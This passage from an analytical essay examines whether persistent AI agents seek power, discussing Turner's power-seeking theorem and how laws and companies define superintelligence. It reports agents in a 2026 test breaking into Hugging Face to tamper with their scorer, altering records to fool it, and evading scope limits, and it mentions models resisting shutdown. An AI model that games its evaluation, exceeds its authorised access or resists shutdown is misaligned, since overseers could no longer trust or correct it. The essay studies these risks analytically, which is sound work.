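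The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. Counting repeated actions can also mislead, because language models sometimes get stuck in loops, so a large number of measurements could come from a loop rather than effort.

The main gap for the any-means agent is that none of the tasks contains a rule it would gain by breaking. If they did, the score could mislead. Suppose getting the lease by nine is worth 1, random actions earn 0, and lying to the cleaner always works. The any-means agent scores 1. The rule-keeping agent, which gets the lease honestly in 30% of cases, scores 0.3, and so does a lazy agent that would lie but makes an effort only 30% of the time. The formula gives scruples and laziness the same score because both leave ability unused.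 The paper recognises that many ethical principles depend on goal-directedness being partial, as when someone wants to make money but not by fraud. A test of dangerous agents would need separate scores for effort within the rules and willingness to break them.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of persistence, researchers would have to hold ability fixed and vary persistence and constraint separately. Lee and colleagues came closest in their simulated offices, where they ran the same models with and without reminders to continue. Violations were much rarer when the user had stated the rule than when it appeared in a document, but the reminders increased them by a larger proportion, about 81% compared with 35%.

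Their design didn't test how firmly the model held the rule, only where the rule appeared, and no agent could finish a task honestly. A fuller experiment might start with one model, train a copy to hold rules more firmly, and check that the two still perform equally well on ordinary tasks. Both would then run in two harnesses, one that stops at the first obstacle and one that keeps the model working for days. Some tasks would be possible within the rules, some only by breaking them, and some not at all. The researchers would count both successes and attempts to break rules, then repeat the experiment with a more able model.

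The three views of where the danger comes from predict different results. The numbers below are invented and show serious breaches per 1,000 runs with high persistence.

| Where the danger lies | Ordinary model, firm limits | Ordinary model, weak limits | Abler model, firm limits | Abler model, weak limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | 1 | 2 | 40 | 50 |
| Unchecked goal pursuit | 1 | 40 | 2 | 50 |
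| The combination | 1 | 3 | 3 | 50 |

All three views predict trouble from an able model with weak limits. The Hugging Face incident and AISI's tests of Astra with its filters off both belong in that column, so people can cite them in support of any of the three. Only the two middle columns can help distinguish the views, and the published evidence for those is limited. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary models with weak limits often break office rules, but breaking an office rule is far from a serious breach.

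Ability is hard to hold fixed. A larger budget raises an agent's measured ability, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how cheating was treated. Researchers would therefore need to measure every variant at the same budget and under the same rules. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence that a model has the right objective when the model is more capable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with the wrong objective may still comply, because compliance can serve that objective.

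The more capable model with weak limits is also dangerous to test. In July, OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, yet the break-in began with a test. Researchers could test the more capable model last, because tests of ordinary models would already show whether persistence and weak limits are enough for serious harm.

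## Whether persistence at a task leads to seeking power

An agent could do serious harm during a task and pose no threat once the task is over. Suppose an agent will use any means to get a lease to a manager's desk. If delivering the lease is its only goal, the danger ends with the delivery. But if it also aims to be better placed for its next errand, it has a reason to copy the cleaner's key, and by the end of the year it might have a copy of every key in the building.

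An agent pursuing a goal unchecked can do serious harm without lasting ambitions, such as destroying a company's files in an afternoon. Loss of control is harder to explain without such ambitions, because in most accounts a system gathers money, computers or access over a long period and uses them against the people trying to correct it. If persistence at tasks tends to develop into this behavior, the incidents of 2026 are early cases of the same problem. Otherwise, people who worry about a takeover have to explain where the ambition would come from.

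### What a single task gives an agent reason to do

Instrumental convergence applies to small goals as well as large ones. Until nine o'clock, the any-means agent has a reason to keep its messaging account and avoid being switched off, because otherwise it can't deliver the lease. Once the manager has the lease, the agent no longer has that reason.

Whether a task also gives an agent a reason to gather resources depends partly on how long the task is. Suppose a job would take an agent ten hours on its current computer, and the agent could spend eight hours acquiring machines that work ten times as fast. Acquiring them would save an hour, because the whole job would then take nine hours. For a five-hour job, acquiring them would raise the total to eight and a half hours. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of a timed chess game, where a player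 who cares most about winning that game shouldn't spend the time accruing resources to invest in better chess.

Some single tasks have no such limit. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an agent whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and which might turn the whole planet into computers to do it. Even an easy task can become open-ended if the agent wants to be certain. An agent that is 99% sure it delivered the right lease can gain up to one percentage point by checking again, and it never has a reason to stop unless checking has some downside for it. So an agent that cares about only one task is safe after the task only if the task ends, which requires a deadline or a point at which the agent treats the job as good enough.

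### The theorem on power-seeking

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), contains the best-known formal argument for a link between goals and power. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions, rather than trying to guess which one a future AI will have.

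They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for the state itself, because the agent is already there. The average is over many reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total over many steps into roughly a reward per step. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

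Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which is a final state, or walk into a corridor that leads to a choice of three other final states. Each final state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The power of being off is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of the corridor is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. An agent that cares almost entirely about the long run will choose to be off only if that state has the highest reward of the four, which happens a quarter of the time.

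The argument doesn't depend on drawing the rewards this way. For any set of rewards that makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for A makes the corridor better. The same works for B and C, so for every reward function that favours being off there are three that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other side plus others, most reward functions favour the larger side. Many environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have this structure.

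The theorem supports only limited conclusions about a task-bound agent. If γ is close to zero, the agent cares only about its next step, and the corridor and the off state are equally likely to have the higher reward. In this example, the chance that being off is optimal is 0.5 − 0.25γ, so it falls from 50% for a completely short-sighted agent to 37.5% when γ is 0.5 and to 25% for a very far-sighted one. The further ahead the agent looks, the more likely it is that staying on is optimal. An agent that cares only about the lease may also be indifferent to what happens after nine o'clock, in which case staying on after that is no better for it than being off.

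Gaining power can also slow an agent down. Suppose a quick route leads to two outcomes, while a slower one leads to the same two and a third. The slower route gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but an agent that prefers to arrive sooner should take it only when the third outcome is the best, which is one time in three. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses a case with the same figures to prove that an action can bring more power and still be optimal less often. An agent that will use any means to meet a deadline therefore probably shouldn't spend time gaining power first.

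The theorem also counts reward functions without showing which ones training tends to produce. Developers don't pick a reward function at random, and if they want an agent that hands back control, they are aiming for one of the minority for which seeking power isn't optimal. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and trained agents aren't optimal. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory to policies that real systems learn, and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. The theorem does rebut the objection that worries about power only project human instincts onto machines, since the proof doesn't assume anything like an instinct.

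In a later reply to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the exact strength of instrumental convergence is still under investigation. They grant that an AI, like most states, might want some power but not badly enough to destroy anyone for it. They also think the argument that AIs will seek power is stronger in hostile conditions, such as a world in which people constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models.

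### Goals learned at several levels

In his Astral Codex Ten post on the July break-in, Scott Alexander explains how training on tasks could give an agent an interest in power that no task called for. He takes the account from *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress that he helped write. On this account, training an agent to succeed gives it goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, repeating the kinds of action that brought success before, and gaining capabilities that make it more successful in general. An agent with that last goal would still have a use for a copied key after delivering the lease.

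Training could lead an agent to seek power even if nobody rewarded power itself. Suppose an agent practises on thousands of different tasks, and extra access helps with 30% of them and gets in the way on 5%. Training would then favour getting access early, before the agent knows whether the task requires it.

Alexander's evidence is much better for some levels than for others. He calls the Hugging Face break-in a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. For the habit of repeating what worked, he cites GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that silently used a calculator to add one and one on about 5% of unrelated questions, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. This habit outlasted the tasks that produced it, but it does not resemble ambition. He offers no comparable case of a model gathering capabilities for their own sake. He leaves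 open whether the July model would have resisted being turned off if a shutdown would have prevented it from getting a good score.

The habit might also explain later evidence that seems to show power-seeking. An agent that always collects login details might be preparing for future tasks, or it might just be repeating an action out of habit, as with adding one and one.

### Different senses of "goal-directed"

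Katja Grace objects that the argument for AI risk switches between kinds of goal-directedness, much as Müller and Cannon say it switches between kinds of intelligence. Companies want systems that can take an objective and achieve it. The argument depends on systems having what Grace calls a zealous drive to control the universe, and she doubts that the systems companies want must have that drive.

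Grace defines a utility maximiser as a system that always does whatever best serves one fixed way of scoring outcomes, given what it believes. Maximisers easily come into conflict. If one aims to make everything red and another aims to make everything a cube, red cubes would satisfy both, but each needs energy and has a reason to take the other's. She uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser. Every real system, including a person, is a pseudo-agent, because perfect maximising takes an impossible amount of computation.

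Weak pseudo-agents are at the mild end. They make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about or changing themselves to pursue it better. Grace imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The machine would not look for strange new ways to get the house tidy, let alone try to get money to pay for them.

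OpenAI's agents were not weak pseudo-agents in July 2026, since they mostly looked for strange new routes to their goals. Grace guessed in 2022 that the systems of the time were closer to the reflex machine, though she added that present systems weren't the concern. That guess no longer fits the leading agents, but her broader distinction still applies, because an agent can search relentlessly for a lease today and an invoice tomorrow without ranking them by importance or having a plan that covers both.

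Some people expect such agents to turn themselves into maximisers, because inconsistent preferences put an agent at a disadvantage. Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it reliably leads to any particular result. In her example, a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges against pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

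She also expects customers to avoid extreme maximisers, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. But she concedes that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. That fits the July incident, in which the company that was broken into wasn't the one running the test.

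### Assigned goals and evolved ones

A reader commenting on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's post *What Does AI Want?* argued that agents now pursue goals for about an hour, that this period is doubling roughly every seven months, and that agents with fairly coherent identities and long-lasting goals will arrive soon. A July 2026 reply, which addresses the reader as Jason, drew a sharper distinction. The reply is almost certainly Boudry's own, since it refers the reader to his earlier essay on HAL 9000.

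Boudry accepts that longer goals bring new risks but says they are still "myopic, pre-programmed objectives". He argues that animals evolved to keep themselves alive, so they carry their goals from one situation to the next and resist interference. An AI agent is assigned its goal and has no stake in continuing to exist apart from that goal. He compares it to a chess engine, which pursues only checkmate but wouldn't resist being switched off just before the winning move.

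Omohundro's chess robot doesn't contradict this, because it is a different kind of machine from the engine. The engine is indifferent to being switched off because its calculations cover only the board, while Omohundro's robot can work out that it won't win games if it is switched off. Current agents are more like the robot in this respect, since they can read about shutdown, plan around it and write messages about it. Boudry is right that evolution didn't give them a fear of death, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume that they have one.

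He also thinks developers should make every objective conditional, so that an AI pursues it only until someone with authority says otherwise, and he doesn't see why that would be impossible. Such a condition is easy to write, but it works only if training makes the agent care about it as well as the goal. The July agents' instructions also set a condition, telling them to use only one particular weakness in the target program and warning that other approaches would fail. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents discussed this limit extensively and went to enormous effort to get around it.

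As evidence, Boudry says that the agents didn't resist once people discovered them, and that Hugging Face's intervention "was the end of it". He wrote this before the outside investigators reported in August. Their report supports him on how the agents responded to losing access to Hugging Face. One agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that its login no longer worked. But most of the agents had stopped running a day earlier, apparently because something external had ended all their runs at once, so the lockout showed only how the few remaining agents responded. The intervention also wasn't the end of the incident, because OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

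Boudry does take seriously one route to self-preservation, which is that a model trained on human writing might imitate people's resistance to dying. He thinks its behaviour could be indistinguishable from real resistance. He supports hard limits on long-running agents that lack proper safeguards, so in practice he and Jason want some of the same precautions.

### How long the training lasts

Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, agrees that training may teach models to deceive. He is also one of Turner's co-authors on the power-seeking theorem, so he doesn't dispute the mathematics. But in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he argued that the goals training produces are likely to be too short-term to lead to the dangerous kind of power-seeking.

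His premise is that developers won't run reinforcement learning on attempts that last a year, but might on attempts that last "a week or a month at most". (The often-repeated figure, "a week at most", comes from the episode summary by his interviewer, Wiblin.) He says the natural prediction is a model that takes any chance to get a high score by the end of that week. Taking over the world is a bad way to do that, and an AI would need a much longer-term goal before a takeover made sense.

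OpenAI's July post on long-horizon models describes systems whose actions may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks". This casts some doubt on the weekly figure, but it describes how long the models can run, not how long each training attempt lasted. A model trained on three-day attempts might run for three weeks. The range in the post also falls within the month that Shah allowed for. Still, Shah's premise could go out of date quickly. He gave the interview before Anthropic released the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, and companies have strong commercial reasons to train on longer projects.

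The premise that training attempts are short is more secure than the inference that the model's goals will be short-term too. Suppose every training attempt ends on a Friday. A model that wants a high score by Friday and one that wants high scores indefinitely would behave almost identically until then and earn almost identical rewards, so training would do little to favour one over the other. Shah concedes that he can't rule out short-term training generalising to longer goals, and Grace says much the same, but both argue that nobody has shown this to be the likely result.

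A model can also do a great deal of harm in a week. The July attack on Hugging Face took only a few days, so a model with a one-week goal could have taken part in all of it. Shah's argument is therefore much less reassuring about future break-ins than about a takeover.

### What the July agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. An AI tool tagged every motive it found in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

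| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

When required to assign each agent one primary motive, the tool tagged the scorer for around 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the tags closely. They also warn that their analysis model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

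On the whole, this behavior matches Shah's prediction that a model would pursue a high score by any means it could find. The attempts to hide evidence also fit that prediction, because the agents tampered with their own records to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An agent with plans for after the test would have had more reason to deceive OpenAI's staff, who could retrain it or shut it down.

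The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details look more like examples of Alexander's general interest in capability. But better access would also have helped with the test, and the agents often reasoned about it that way. Some were vaguer, such as one that later became a main coordinator. It hoped to find something new in other agents' records and noted that this could "help broader ecosystem".

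Helping the group is the hardest behaviour to explain as stubbornness about a single task. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. One agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, after reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with something left to gain will try to preserve itself. An agent that thinks its own task is lost has nothing to protect, but that doesn't give it a reason to help anyone else. A researcher at OpenAI suggested that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, in which case helping the group may also be a habit.

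When the group's interest conflicted with an agent's own score, the agent sometimes chose its score. One agent had planned to leave something running after its own run ended to tell the others about the scorer. Minutes before submitting its answer, the agent deleted it, having decided that the benefit didn't justify the risk to its task.

In July, Alexander asked whether the AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way in. The investigation describes a relevant case. An agent thought of emailing the owner of a private dataset, worried that this might count as manipulation, and asked the other agents for their consent. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical concerns stopped the plan. This is only one case, and the same agents were breaking into a company at the time, but it suggests that their persistence had some limits.

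### What would count as ambition that outlasts a task

Continuing to work after a task is finished is evidence of a lasting ambition only if the agent knows the task is finished. The July agents that kept working after obtaining their flags mistakenly believed their task was unfinished, so their behavior isn't evidence of such an ambition.

Resisting shutdown is also ambiguous evidence of seeking power. Researchers have reported models acting to avoid shutdown or replacement in test scenarios, but an agent might do this to finish its current task. Announcing the shutdown after the agent had delivered its work and received credit for it would be a better test. Keeping useful access isn't suspicious in itself either, since the rule-keeping agent also needs its messaging account. Shah points out that most convergent subgoals are a good idea for well-behaved agents too.

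A choice between the current task and future power would be better evidence. Suppose the any-means agent has the lease in its tray at ten to nine and passes an unattended master key that it could copy only by delivering the lease late. An agent that cares only about the lease will drive past. If the agent stops to copy the key in 30% of runs, it is giving up its task for something else in those runs.

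The agent might still be copying keys out of habit. Researchers could repeat the test in a building that the agent knows will be demolished the next day. If it still copied the key in 30% of runs, it would probably be acting from habit. If the rate fell to 2%, the agent would be taking account of the key's later usefulness, which an ambition requires.

The strongest evidence of power-seeking would be agents pursuing the same aim in unrelated tasks. For example, an agent might hide login details during a hacking test, and a later copy might use them during an ordinary coding job to avoid being retrained. The message board shows that agents can pass plans to their successors, but the plans Wijk and colleagues describe were mostly about beating the same test. Their investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

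## What the word superintelligence changes in law, company decisions and public debate

Wijk and colleagues could describe the July agents' goals and actions without deciding whether any of them was a superintelligence. Lawmakers and companies can't always avoid that kind of decision, because a rule has to specify which systems it covers, and several recent proposals use the word "superintelligence" to do that. Since September 2026, the word has had a second, official meaning in the United States, which covers almost any program people would call AI.

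### The US order of September 2026

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The order doesn't change the wording of existing statutes, and agencies don't have to change regulations, contracts or grants they have already issued.

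Hindustan Times printed the order's full text, which begins with reasons for the change. The main reason it gives is that today's systems go far beyond what scientists had in mind when they named the field, and help Americans do previously impossible things in "science, medicine, and nearly every other domain of human endeavour". That phrase resembles Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest", but the order is describing what people can achieve with the technology and doesn't claim that the technology outperforms them.

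Trump gave his own explanation to the UN General Assembly a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reports. He also let his social media followers choose between two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hindustan Times also gives a political motive, to improve the reputation of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. If that was the aim, the word was an odd choice, since many people know it from warnings about human extinction.

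In official US usage, "Super Intelligence" currently means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, gives that definition as any machine that pursues objectives set by people and does so by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. A spam filter qualifies because it decides which messages reach an inbox, and so does a chess engine. All three agents at the records room also qualify, including the stopping agent. The any-means agent is therefore a super intelligence under this definition, but its persistence and willingness to lie don't affect whether it qualifies.

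This definition may be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November, 60 days, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities described at the start of the text. He also had to assess whether it should modify or replace the existing definition of AI, and identify any changes needed in other laws. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*, which reviewed where the new term applied at the end of November, mentions no proposal. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to send the draft to the president but didn't require anyone to publish it.

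The proposal could matter more than the renaming. Mondaq points out that many federal contracts, grant programmes and reporting duties use the current definition of AI. If Congress replaced it with one that covered only the most advanced systems, some of those duties might no longer apply to a simple agent that fetches documents. Until Congress acts, the laws cover the same technologies as before.

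### Who has adopted the term

Federal agencies have begun to comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, is updating its communications, Mondaq reports. The Food and Drug Administration started using the new term on 16 November and said this imposed no new obligations on companies that submit information to it. The White House also used the term for America.gov, a portal where people can ask about government services in plain language.

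Trump wants companies to adopt the term "super intelligence" too. On 28 November he complained that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial", and wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory", according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. He didn't specify who would have to use it, and the SEC had announced no formal change by the end of the month. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), the SEC could issue guidance and question companies that use other words in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as a violation of free speech.

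Such a rule would make company filings harder to interpret. A company with a customer service chatbot and a company that claimed its AI was close to outperforming people at everything would have to describe their products with the same two words, so investors would need another way to tell the claims apart.

The industry is so far divided over the term. On third-quarter earnings calls, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX said "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, which relays these findings from CNBC, lists marketing, a wish to please the White House and real conviction as possible motives.

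China has accepted the term only in part. In September, US officials announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing and said that both sides had agreed to the name. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, but the Chinese statement of 26 September, as reported by The Express Tribune, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be harmless while the two governments are only arranging to talk. Before they could agree to limit "super intelligence", they would have to settle whether they meant all AI or only systems that surpass people.

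### A demand for a ban under two meanings

A week before Trump signed the order, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already referred to hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks. Campaigners had used it in that sense in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably.

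If the term had its official US meaning instead of the signatories' own, the same demand would stop work on spam filters and route planners. Few of the signatories can have wanted that, and a reader who knew only the official meaning might reasonably dismiss them as cranks. Conversely, people who hear that super intelligence already answers questions about government services may see no reason to fear its arrival.

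Neither meaning suits someone worried about unchecked goal pursuit. Under the standard meaning, the ban doesn't cover a narrow, persistent agent, however much damage it does. Under the official meaning, the ban covers that agent but treats the agent that stops at the locked door the same way.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, avoids some of this trouble by supplying its own definition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) explains that the bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the first criterion as surpassing human cognitive abilities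 across most fields, which is close to the standard definition of superintelligence.

The second part also covers systems without broad abilities. Dung suggested that superiority in a few strategically important domains might be enough to overpower humanity, and such a system would fall under the ban even if it performed poorly at everything else. But because this part is about what a system can do, it would also cover one that could disempower humanity and reliably refused to. It wouldn't cover ChaosGPT, the agent that someone had told to cause harm, because ChaosGPT was far too weak. The any-means agent is outside the ban for the same reason.

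Another provision of the bill might still cover some less capable systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would restrict certain systems that show dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which could order people to disconnect a potentially dangerous system from the internet or disable it. That power would be more useful than a ban on superintelligence against a group of agents like those in July.

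Trump's order wouldn't change what this bill prohibits, since a court would apply the bill's own definition. The new meaning is more likely to cause trouble in public debate, where people hear about a "superintelligence ban" without seeing a definition. The bill is unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress, and the House and Senate versions were still in committee when The Standard reported on them.

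### Rules based on computing power, revenue and incidents

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in US Congress exactly a year before Trump signed his order. The bill defines artificial superintelligence but bases its main duty on something else. According to Congress Docket, which summarises legislation, the features in the bill's definition include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Long-term autonomous operation is fairly close to persistence and has no counterpart in Bostrom's definition. But an agent of ordinary ability that ran unsupervised for months would still lack superhuman cognitive performance.

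Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would require developers to submit a system for government testing if its training crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or basic arithmetical steps. The Sanders-Casar bill would set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which its new department would adjust each year. The bill would halt the training, modification and release of systems above that threshold until safety rules were in place.

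Engineers often estimate training operations by multiplying six by the number of adjustable values in the model and by the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion values that learns from 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the lower threshold. With 200 billion values, it needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is.

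However, the calculation leaves out what happens after training. The three office agents run the same model, so they all fall on the same side of any such threshold. A company could also run a small model in a harness that keeps it working for a month and stay under the threshold, because running a model doesn't count as training it. In Lee and colleagues' simulated offices, a small model improperly released a grant payment after two reminders.

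California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, adds a revenue test. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the paperwork, but an agent that deceives people is no safer when its developer has low revenue.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the California law both use computing power to determine which developers they cover, but they also define incidents by what an AI system does. In the bill, an "adverse AI incident" can involve loss of control, a threat to critical infrastructure or scheming, and attempts count too. The California law's incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke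 it is excluded. Counting attempts is particularly useful because a failed attempt shows a bad propensity before the system can do much harm.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

Companies also set thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Platformer reports that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model could meet this standard without being any good at medicine or law.

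Somebody still has to decide when a model has reached the level. Platformer reported in July that AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's models had already reached it. OpenAI didn't reply when Platformer asked. The company first applied the label on 1 September, to GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

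Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI therefore held back this whole model because of how it tended to behave, after restricting part of the earlier one because of its capabilities.

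The two problems call for different precautions. If a model has a dangerous skill, the company can try to recognise and block requests for it. A model that tends to exceed its authority could do so during any task, including fetching a lease, so the company has no obvious category of requests to block. This may be why OpenAI held back all of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The contrast is imperfect because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI found also attacked targets outside the scope of a test. OpenAI may have judged the later model's behaviour to be worse, or it may have become more cautious after several incidents that summer. Ability also matters to the second decision, because a model that acts outside its scope is much more alarming if it is good at hacking.

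OpenAI could make both decisions without having to ask whether a model was superintelligent, and a rule that applied only to superintelligence might not have led to either one. The table shows how different rules would treat two of the systems compared earlier, the narrow agent that only fetches documents and the broad system that only answers questions.

| Definition or rule | What it depends on | Applies to the narrow, tenacious agent? | Applies to the broad question-answerer? |
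|---|---|---|---|
| US order | The legal definition of AI | Yes | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Outperforming people at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | Yes, or very nearly |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Exceeding human cognition, or being able to disempower humanity | No | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar pause | 10²⁵ training operations | Only if its model is large | Almost certainly |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Only if its model is large | Probably |
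| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Ability to break into well-defended systems | No, though a hacking agent might qualify | Possibly, if someone gives it tools |
| Test of staying within authorised scope | What the system does when a rule blocks it | Yes | Yes, but there is little to test |

Only the last row is likely to single out the narrow agent for the right reason. It is also the only row where the rule-keeping agent would do better than the any-means agent.

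### Whether names change people's judgement

The Tom's Guide article on the rebranding argues that calling a chatbot a superintelligence suggests it knows better than its user. People might then check its answers less carefully or let it do more on their behalf. This is plausible and has some support from older experiments.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, described automated decision systems to 397 people in one study and 622 in another, using various names for the systems. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The effect might be weaker now, because most people had never used a modern chatbot at the time, and someone who uses one every day has better evidence about it than its name.

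In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied the description of an AI instead of its name. All participants talked to the same conversational AI, but the researchers told some that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Those who believed that it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy and more effective. This suggests that describing a system's motives can shape people's opinion of it as much as describing its intelligence. Calling an agent "highly persistent" might therefore make people wary in a way that calling it "highly capable" does not.

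Neither study tested "super intelligence", and both mostly measured opinions. A better experiment would label the same assistant "AI" for some people and "super intelligence" for others, insert some mistakes, and count how many each group caught. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and users check 20% of answers from the "AI" but only 15% from the "super intelligence". If checking always reveals a mistake, users miss 80 mistakes with the first label and 85 with the second. In this example, even a noticeable loss of caution would do less harm than a small increase in the error rate. The loss of caution would matter more for an agent that can act, since one unchecked action can be much worse than one wrong answer.

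### How much depends on the label

People who think the label matters can point out that laws, contracts and budgets depend on categories. A laboratory told to watch for superintelligence would probably test a model on physics, medicine and law, and the any-means agent would get an ordinary score. If the laboratory were told to watch for unauthorised action instead, it would test whether the agent bypasses access restrictions. Voters who think the danger begins only when machines surpass people at everything may also pay little attention to a less capable system that is already breaking rules.

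People can also argue about the word for so long that they never examine the system. Casey Newton complains in Platformer that those who dismiss the dangers of AI are "obsessed with the definitions of terms". He adds that a company whose servers an AI is breaking into probably won't care whether the AI is sentient. It probably won't care whether the AI is superintelligent either. Fox News presenter Shannon Bream similarly said on air that whatever people call the technology, "the questions are still the same".

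People can describe a system's capability, propensity and access separately instead of using a label. For the any-means agent, they might say that it writes convincing messages, lies in 30% of runs (an invented figure) when a rule blocks its task, and can message any member of staff but has no keys. An office manager would learn much more from this than from either meaning of "superintelligence", and could see that taking away the messaging account would help.

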